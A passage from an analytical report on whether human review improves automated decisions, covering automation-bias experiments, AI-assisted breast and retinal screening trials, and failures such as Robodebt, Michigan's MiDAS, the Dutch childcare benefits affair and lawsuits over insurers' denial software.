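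Suppose one patient in five has a condition, and a certain shadow on the X-ray is four times as likely in patients who have it as in patients who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of the condition at 50%. The AI then flags the X-ray as suspicious because it has detected the same shadow. The chance is still 50%, because the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account. A radiologist who treats the flag as new evidence of equal strength would raise the estimate to 80%.

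People who give good advice too little weight lose only some of its benefit, but people who count the same evidence twice can do worse than they would with no advice. Some of the radiologists' estimates did get worse. The AI helped when it predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also did harm when the radiologist, working alone, would have been confident that nothing was wrong. A vague prediction apparently led some of them to abandon a correct conclusion.

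The researchers calculated that the best arrangement, a form of deferral, would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction, and few to a radiologist who does. This is a problem for laws that require a reviewer to know how to interpret the software's output, because they are based on the assumption that reviewers decide better when they see it.

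### Explanations, training and accountability

Showing people the AI's reasons is the most popular remedy, but it has a mixed record. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence reliably changed how well people and AI did together. In the same data, Berger and colleagues found that when people received explanations without learning the right answers, the combination did 0.31 worse than the better of the two working alone. When people received both, the combination did 0.3 better, though that could be chance. Explanations may be most useful to people who have had the chance to learn which ones go with wrong answers.

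The format of the explanation also seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists received a model's diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step account of the model's reasoning. The step-by-step account raised accuracy most, by about 12 percentage points over no AI and 7 points over the diagnosis alone.

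A gain like this does not show that the radiologists became better at noticing mistakes. If a model is usually right, an explanation that simply persuades people to follow it will raise their accuracy but also make them accept more of the model's errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Training alone is not enough. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all completed 20 hours of instruction in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they still scored 14 points lower when given bad advice. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial did not include any. Agarwal's radiologists had seen 50 example cases with the AI's predictions and passed a comprehension test. Paying them extra for accuracy did not significantly change how the AI affected them.

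Warnings about the particular case have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training considered six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a standard test, and a score and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation. The light was based on ratings from three other language models. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

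This result is promising because the light gives doctors a reason to look harder at some recommendations than at others. But software did much of the checking, so the result may support using several models as much as it supports using a doctor. The researchers had also planted the errors, and other models may be worse at spotting the mistakes a model makes on its own, particularly if they tend to make the same ones.

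Accountability can reduce automation bias if people have to answer for the right thing. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga and colleagues, cites research by Skitka and colleagues in which volunteers made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Having to account for other things, such as their speed, did not have this effect. Officials often have to answer for only one kind of mistake, as bail judges do when they face a competitive election.

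### From experiments to real cases

Paid volunteers may not represent officials well, but the evidence is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no reliable difference between types of participant, while the 2026 one found that online workers gained less from AI than other people did. Agarwal's radiologists were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for patients, so professionals in an experiment can behave much as they do at work.

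The written cases are a bigger problem because someone has already gathered the facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones, which removes much of what a human reviewer might contribute. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without doctors, partly because doctors had selected and summarised the information that GPT-4 received. Experiments with a fixed file also can't measure the advantage a welfare official gains by phoning a claimant or asking for a missing pay slip. Researchers have begun to use more realistic settings. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with a live AI assistant reached the right diagnosis about 75% of the time, compared with 62% without it, though the researchers also saw signs of overreliance.

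Experiments could also make reviewers look better than they are. In both trials with planted errors, half of the recommendations were wrong. An official who checks software that is wrong in 2% of cases may go for days without seeing a mistake, and the aviation research suggests that people who rely on a dependable aid stop looking for mistakes. But real mistakes can be more obvious than planted ones, as the faulty scores in Allegheny County may have been.

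Evidence from hospitals is similarly varied. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs as a result. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed real patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not tell from the specialists' notes which specialists had received the chatbot's report, so wholesale copying is unlikely. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists using AI to look for blood clots in the lungs agreed with 84% of its positive findings and 97% of its negative ones, but these rates alone do not show how often they were right to disagree.

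## Screening trials in which software replaced a human reader

A screening programme can test whether it needs a human reader by removing one and counting the cancers that turn up later. Breast screening suits this test because European programmes commonly use two readers. In *independent double reading*, two radiologists examine the same mammogram without seeing each other's conclusions. In Germany, if either suspects cancer, they discuss the scan with a senior radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that using two readers doubles the labour even though the vast majority of scans are normal. Double reading also misses some cancers. In Germany, it caught about 70% of them between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

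### One reader instead of two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read high-risk scans. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so every 100 scans needed about 110 readings instead of 200. This reduction is close to the 44% drop in workload that the researchers measured.

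The main test was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported those results. The figures for cancers found at screening come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, and those for false alarms from Newsmax's *AI-Assisted Mammograms Detect More Breast Cancers* (2026).

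| | With AI, one or two readers | Without AI, two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Newsmax reported this as a 12% reduction, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned to accept the AI procedure as long as they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers, or about one extra case for every 2,800 women. The data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the procedure passed narrowly.

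Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only 0.2 fewer were found afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Unless they are due to chance, the remaining extra cancers must be ones that women in the other group still had without knowing it, or ones that would never have harmed them. Finding the first kind early can save lives, but finding the second kind leads to unnecessary treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the researchers measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis.

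The MASAI trial compared scans read by software and one radiologist with scans read by two radiologists, so it cannot show what the remaining radiologist contributed. Gommers said the results do not support replacing staff, because at least one radiologist still read every scan.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing the removal of the last human reader. Two radiologists and software assessed the same scans, so the researchers could compare different combinations. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, software with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and software alone found 2% fewer. The radiologist therefore seemed to add about 6%, though the estimates are imprecise enough that the true contribution could be close to zero. Even with "software alone", radiologists discussed the scans it flagged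 before any woman was recalled.

A UK trial is now testing software as the second reader of mammograms at 30 sites, with about 700,000 women (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

### People checking software, and software checking people

The German PRAIM study is larger than MASAI but less reliable, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the AI, but two radiologists still read every scan. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

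Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. More than half of the difference was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

These figures rely on a statistical correction, because some radiologists used the AI for scans it had labelled normal and then switched to their old software for the harder ones. The correction gives most weight to scans with similar ratings from teams of radiologists who worked both with and without the AI. Before the correction, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 and the control group had 38.4, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the correction being right.

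In the study's AI group, radiologists also read the 154,891 scans that the software had labelled normal. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. The other 1,885 recalls were false alarms, so reading these scans did more good than harm only if missing a cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Many people would say that it is, but each reading took 39 seconds on average, so reading all of these scans once would take about 1,700 hours.

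The software also alerted radiologists when they judged a scan normal but it rated the scan highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of 2,233 alerts. This led to 541 recalls, which found 204 cancers, so there were fewer than two false alarms for each cancer. It is still unknown whether radiologists were right to dismiss the other 1,156 alerts, which is another instance of the selective labels problem.

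The "normal" label may have made radiologists less careful, a form of automation bias. Among scans that the software rated normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the control group, where neither reader used the AI viewer. However, the comparison includes only 45 cancers, and the radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI viewer.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans the AI labelled normal. Screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls and 57% less reading.

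### Scans that no radiologist reads

Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, compared double reading with a strategy in which software cleared low-risk scans and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The study covered 31,301 women who had mammograms between 2022 and 2024. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reported that the workload fell by more than 60%. Cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Clearing a scan without a human reading it cannot cause a recall or find a cancer, so both increases must have come from the AI's help with the scans that people read.

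On 2 September 2026, Vara announced that it had received European certification for software that may report a mammogram as normal with no radiologist involved, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026). At least one radiologist must read every scan that the software does not report as normal.

Vara says that its monitoring system helps it meet the AI Act's requirement for human oversight, according to MedTech Dive. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that the system sets the threshold for each site and tracks daily performance and equipment changes. This puts people on the loop, where they could notice if the software began to clear too many scans but not if it missed one woman's cancer. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so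 regulators have not yet had to decide whether such monitoring is enough.

### Diabetic eye disease

American regulators had accepted diagnosis without a human reader eight years earlier, in April 2018, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs after four hours of training. Unless the images are too poor to use, the software advises either referral to an eye specialist or another test later.

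Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested software that detects diabetic retinopathy on 900 patients at 10 clinics. They compared its results with those of expert graders, who had better photographs and a second type of scan. Under targets the researchers had discussed with the FDA beforehand, the software had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%, though the true detection rate could plausibly have been as low as 82%. Another 33 patients had unusable images, and 10 of them had the disease, so patients without a result need a retest or a specialist.

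The trial did not compare the software with a doctor in the clinic. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes detected between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. They also report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, so for many patients the alternative to the software was no examination. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that autonomous screening raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100% in a later randomised trial.

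In its summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, the FDA reasoned that a repeat screening could catch a missed case because the disease progresses slowly, and that a false alarm would send the patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see every year anyway. The FDA also required warnings that the software does not look for other conditions, such as glaucoma, which a specialist might notice. The manufacturer accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

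### Who handled which cases

| | What software did alone | What people did | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Chose one reader or two | Read every scan | Less than a 20% rise in interval cancers |
| PRAIM | Nothing | Read every scan twice | At most 10% fewer cancers found and 10% more recalls |
| Córdoba | Cleared low-risk scans | Read the rest twice | Only scans with a risk score of 7 or less go unread |
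| Vara's 2026 certification | Clears scans it classes as normal | Read the rest at least once | A threshold for each site |
| IDx-DR | Clears or refers patients | Examine everyone it refers | More than 85% of cases detected and 82.5% of others cleared |

These limits are the most harm the researchers or regulators would accept in return for saved labour or better access. California's exceptions for hiring and pay software require that the software "works" but set no such limit.

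A threshold that is safe in one place may not be safe in another. When researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 British sites without letting it affect patients' care, they found that the new scans differed from the earlier ones and had to reset the threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They had earlier tested the software on 115,973 mammograms and found no systematic differences in performance between demographic groups. Abràmoff and colleagues also found no significant effect of race or sex on how often IDx-DR detected the disease, but only 198 of their patients had it, so they could have missed a moderate gap.

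### Why credit, work and benefits are different

A screening programme eventually learns about many of its mistakes, because a woman whose cancer the readers missed may be diagnosed within two years. A bank that removed its human reviewers could count the loans that went bad, but it would not find out which rejected applicants would have repaid. A welfare office could reinvestigate a random sample of its refusals, though that would use some of the staff time it had hoped to save.

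The woman being screened and the screening programme also want roughly the same thing: to find a dangerous cancer if she has one and leave her alone if she does not. By contrast, a lender that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one has reason to turn away many people who would repay. It could show that removing its reviewers did not reduce profits, even if wrongful refusals went up. An employer has even less reason to worry about rejecting a good applicant if the next one is just as good.

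In Córdoba and under Vara's certification, software can clear a woman's scan on its own, but a radiologist must agree before she is recalled. The equivalent for a lender would be software that approves loans on its own and passes every likely refusal to a person. California's SB 1120 similarly lets health insurers use software to approve care but requires a clinician to make any decision to refuse it. Nothing in these trials supports refusals made with no human involved, such as Svea Ekonomi's refusal of the Finnish applicant.

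Cancer is also rare, which makes it easier to find a large group of cases that software can safely handle alone. Radiologists in PRAIM found one cancer in about 7,700 scans that the software had labelled normal. Few lenders could identify a group of borrowers that safe, let alone a group of applicants they could refuse with so few mistakes. A mammogram also contains most of what a reader needs, whereas a bank advisor can learn more by asking a customer, for example about a severance payment.

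## Automated systems that failed without working human review

The breast screening programmes counted missed cancers before they replaced a reader with software. Welfare agencies in Australia and Michigan took staff out of decisions without a comparable test, and how often the software was wrong became known mostly through appeals, audits and court cases. In the Netherlands and in American health insurance, people still signed the decisions, so those cases are evidence about whether nominal human review prevents errors.

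### Robodebt

Australians on social security have to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. In July 2015 the Department of Human Services began a scheme, which the public came to call Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. According to Information Age, software compared people's reported earnings with the tax office's income records. Those records often gave a total for the year, which the software divided evenly among the fortnights, a method officials called income averaging.

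In a simplified example with invented figures, a student earns A$26,000 working full-time for half the year, then claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings while on them. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes A$5,200, when she actually owes nothing.

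An expert who reported to the later inquiry explained in The Conversation that averaging assumes steady earnings all year. People without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings, particularly students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Before Robodebt, a member of staff would look into a mismatch and could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department told the claimant to explain the mismatch, which could mean finding payslips from five years earlier. If the claimant did not explain it, the department used the averaged figure. This shifted the burden of proof from the department to the claimant.

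Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people.

Robodebt's errors had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the Australian government kept the scheme until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. A court found the method unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

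The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022, found that the scheme's use of averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. She also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

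Some of these debts did get sound human review. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the tribunal that hears social security appeals rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was running. Each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept averaging other people's incomes. Huq's objection that correcting one file leaves the faulty system in place applies to Robodebt.

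### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan built MiDAS, its system for unemployment insurance claims, under financial pressure. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3%, and in 2010 the unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment agency's fraud detection system, looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. It sent claimants questions and could treat a missing answer as grounds for finding fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that the designers meant it to operate without human oversight. It ran that way from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, deciding cases that went back as far as 2007. According to Government Technology, the agency has acknowledged that it falsely accused about 20,000 people in that period. Some faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

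The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from a state review of some of the 53,633 fraud cases that the system flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) specified that this rate applies to findings the computer made by itself. Psyche's figure of about 85% describes a different set of cases, but in both sets the great majority of the people accused were innocent.

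The agency also re-examined about 28,000 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. Government Technology describes the error rate as lower than for the fully automated findings, but still significant. This is the closest thing to a comparison of MiDAS with and without human involvement. It favours involving people, but cases were not assigned at random and staff may have handled a different kind of claim. Even in these cases, some human involvement was not enough to make the findings reliable.

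Local journalists, appeals and the state's auditor exposed the problem. In autumn 2015, two years after the system's launch, Michigan's unemployment agency said that employees would start double-checking its findings, according to FOX 17 (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the auditor, only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, and in 2014 the agency failed to notify people properly, so they could not appeal in time. Many people who needed human review therefore had no chance to request it. The people affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

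### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a risk-scoring model picked out childcare benefit claims for closer inspection. An official still examined the file, but usually without knowing why the model had picked it.

The Dutch tax office, which pays childcare benefit, treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the cost, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). It regarded dual nationality as suspicious and stopped benefits without explanation. It also demanded back the full amount, sometimes over the smallest mistakes, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). In a hypothetical case, a mother who had received €10,000 and paid €200 too little towards childcare could owe the whole €10,000.

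In one case, the office ordered a couple to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Their penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000 as they fell behind, and the authorities took their two daughters into care, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, but every exact count is uncertain. One of the two DutchNews articles says that social workers removed over 1,600 children from affected families, and the other says that courts removed 3,104. Neither figure is a count of the children who would have stayed at home if the tax office had not accused their parents. The number of victims is also disputed. In June 2026 NRC reported, citing internal memos and seven people closely involved, that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims,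 according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, those payments would total at least €600 million.

The first of two parliamentary inquiries concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part in the wrong done to parents accused of childcare fraud, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The second inquiry's report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), found that government agencies had acted unlawfully and that the courts had offered no protection.

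The judges' role in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the most troubling part for anyone who sees human review as the remedy. The judges were independent, could overturn the decisions and heard parents' arguments, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. The software affected which parents came under scrutiny, and may have done so unfairly, but people had chosen the rule that turned a €200 mistake into a €10,000 debt, and any reviewer who applied that rule faithfully would confirm the debt.

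### Doctors who sign in bulk

American health insurers generally promise that a clinician decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. Lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth allege that the clinician's review had become a formality. No court has yet decided whether that is true.

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system checks whether Cigna covers a claimed procedure for the diagnosis code on the claim. Cigna says it uses the system for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, according to Healthcare Dive. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*. At that speed, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time.

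Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that its doctors signed off denials in batches without opening the files. Cigna says in the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and would reverse a denial on appeal if they received evidence of medical need. In its formal reply to the lawsuit, Cigna also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna (2025)).

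The lawsuit also alleges that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in one month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). Even if she did nothing else for 160 working hours, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. In that time she could confirm the software's finding that a code was not on the list, but she could not find out why the patient's doctor ordered the test.

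So far the court has decided only which claims may go ahead. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) bars three of the six plaintiffs from suing over the use of PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that their insurance claims had never gone through it and they had none to the contrary. The judge also dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits themselves, but he let other plaintiffs argue that Cigna had broken its duty to them. In his view, treating a medical director as having made a decision when that person merely "pushes the button" contradicts the plain language of the plan, Courthouse News reported. The allegations would therefore amount to a breach if they were true.

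By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which lists a previously set trial date of 30 November 2027. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

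The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million others. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. The newsletter also describes internal documents from naviHealth, the subsidiary that made the software, which set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so they had a strong reason not to depart from the software's estimates even though they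 had the power to.

Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth asked who had developed its nH Predict software. The company objected that the request rested on a "faulty premise" because the software does not make coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left that dispute for later but required UnitedHealth to produce documents about how it developed, used and oversaw the software. The order also cited a 2024 US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase could have come from software replacing doctors or from doctors applying a stricter policy themselves, and the rate does not show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

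In the surviving contract claims, the plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians" and did not keep the promise. Whether the software was more accurate than the doctors may therefore not decide the case. The plaintiffs' request to represent a class is due by 31 December 2026, and the US District Court for the District of Minnesota expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

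### How to read appeal statistics

The complaint over nH Predict alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts have described the 90% figure as the system's error rate, but it is the success rate of a very small, self-selected group.

Better figures exist for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Members can choose direct government coverage (traditional Medicare) or a private insurer's plan (Medicare Advantage). Both require advance approval for some treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the numbers in the first three rows. The last three rows are calculated from them.

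| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused, fully or partly | 4.1 million (7.7%) | 72,029 (27.6%) |
| Share of refusals appealed | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, fully or partly | 80.7% | 28.7% |
| Appeals | about 470,000 | about 4,600 |
| Share of all refusals overturned | 9.3% | 1.8% |
| Share of refusals that could have been wrong | 9% to 98% | 2% to 95% |

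The last row assumes that every appeal was decided correctly. The low end also assumes that nobody who accepted a refusal was entitled to the treatment, and the high end assumes that everybody was. The ranges overlap almost completely, so these figures cannot show which programme wrongly refuses more people, even though appeals succeed nearly three times as often in one as in the other. The refusal rates are not comparable either, because traditional Medicare requires approval for only a few services, some of them prone to overuse. Not all of these decisions come from software, and the figures do not separate the ones that do.

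Suppose two insurers each refuse 1,000 requests, receive 100 appeals and grant 80 of them. The first insurer wrongly refused 100 requests, and 80 of those patients appealed, along with 20 of the 900 patients it rightly refused. The second wrongly refused 800, and one in ten of all refused patients appealed, whether or not the refusal was right. Their published statistics are identical, but the second insurer made eight times as many wrongful refusals.

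A successful appeal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked required documents, in which case the refusal was correct on the information available and the appeal succeeded because somebody supplied more. The statistics also do not show whether any of the 48.7 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers approved in full should have been refused.

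People who don't appeal may be content with the decision, but there are many other possible reasons. In Michigan people did not get proper notice, and Dutch parents did not get reasons. One of the Cigna plaintiffs received a letter that mentioned PxDx, but says he learned from a ProPublica article that the company was using it to review claims. People may also be too ill to appeal, or may not think $50 is worth an afternoon. Cigna says most patients who saw a doctor in its network should not have had to pay the refused bill, so some who didn't appeal may not have been harmed.

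The appeal rate does not predict the success rate in any simple way. Kaiser's Medicare Advantage patients appealed only 1.6% of refusals and won about half the time, the lowest success rate of any large insurer. In traditional Medicare, patients appealed about as rarely over medical equipment (1.5%), but those appeals succeeded more often (64%) than appeals over other services. The only way to learn the error rate among people who did not appeal is to have someone decide a sample of their cases again. When Michigan did something like this, it found an error rate of 93%, very close to the 92% of appeals in which people had overturned the fraud finding. But nobody could have known the appeals were representative until the state reviewed the other cases.

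### Bad software or missing humans

Critics of human review can accept all of this and still reply that Robodebt and MiDAS were bad systems, so their failures are not evidence about the effect of removing people from accurate ones. The critics are right about the arithmetic. MiDAS was so inaccurate that even a poor reviewer would have reduced its errors, as would switching it off, but this does not show that a person would improve software that is wrong 2% of the time.

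The reply fits the Dutch affair less well, because the parents would still have had to repay everything even if the software had flagged every incorrect form and no correct ones. It does not settle the insurance cases either, because no published test shows how accurate PxDx or nH Predict is.

A bigger difficulty is that somebody has to identify which systems are accurate before removing the reviewers. This would have been easy in Australia and Michigan. Anyone who knew that Australian benefits depended on fortnightly earnings could have seen that a yearly average was the wrong measure, and Holmes called the method "patently unreliable" in the preface that the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. In Michigan, staff who had checked 20 of the system's fraud findings by hand would have expected to find 18 or 19 wrong.

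The organisations best placed to check these systems stood to gain from the errors. Australia's government had proposed Robodebt as a budget measure, and Michigan's agency was in debt. ProPublica reported that PxDx might save Cigna millions of dollars a year when members did not appeal. A wrongful refusal that nobody challenges looks like a saving in the accounts, so an organisation can sincerely believe that its software is working well.

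Trials of medical software set a target in advance and compared the results with answers that experts had reached separately. California's exceptions for software that "works" let the employer judge first whether it does, and Michigan's agency was in roughly the same position. The cases are therefore strong evidence against removing reviewers solely because an organisation says its own system is accurate.

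These cases are much weaker evidence for having a human look at every decision. Reopening a few dozen files would have exposed MiDAS's errors and taken far less work than reviewing more than 50,000 findings, and it could have covered people who never received a notice. Even that might not have been enough in Australia, where the department kept using averaging despite a long run of tribunal decisions against it.

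## Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

Some reasons for wanting a human decision do not depend on who makes fewer mistakes. They still apply when a human reviewer would make the software's results worse, so the question is how many extra mistakes they justify. Suppose a hypothetical benefits office uses software that wrongly refuses 5 of every 100 qualified claimants, and officials working without it would wrongly refuse 10. If officials decided the claims of 1,000 qualified families, 50 more families would go without money. A reason can justify that only if it matters a great deal and the office cannot satisfy it with fewer wrongful refusals.

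### Being heard

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that courts differ from other ways of settling disputes because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and arguments. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, argues that law shows people respect by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) draws on both to explain why people might object to robot judges. On either view, a claimant should have a hearing even if it will not change the result.

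Huq doubts that the law values participation for its own sake. The best American example he finds is the constitutional right of criminal defendants to choose their lawyer or represent themselves. But most defendants use it to choose someone to speak for them, and those who represent themselves have to follow formal rules they may not understand. A criminal court may be as opaque to a bewildered defendant as an algorithm. Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which people who grow up with machines may not share.

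Huq accepts that current law is only a rough guide to what people are owed, and that legal examples probably cannot refute someone who thinks a state is legitimate only if it hears people personally. Hearing people may also have a practical benefit. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people who had a chance to be heard by an official are more likely to obey the law afterwards, although other researchers have challenged this finding.

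A hearing is worth little if nobody responds. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites a survey of social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many of these had trouble, such as finding no instructions or never getting a reply.

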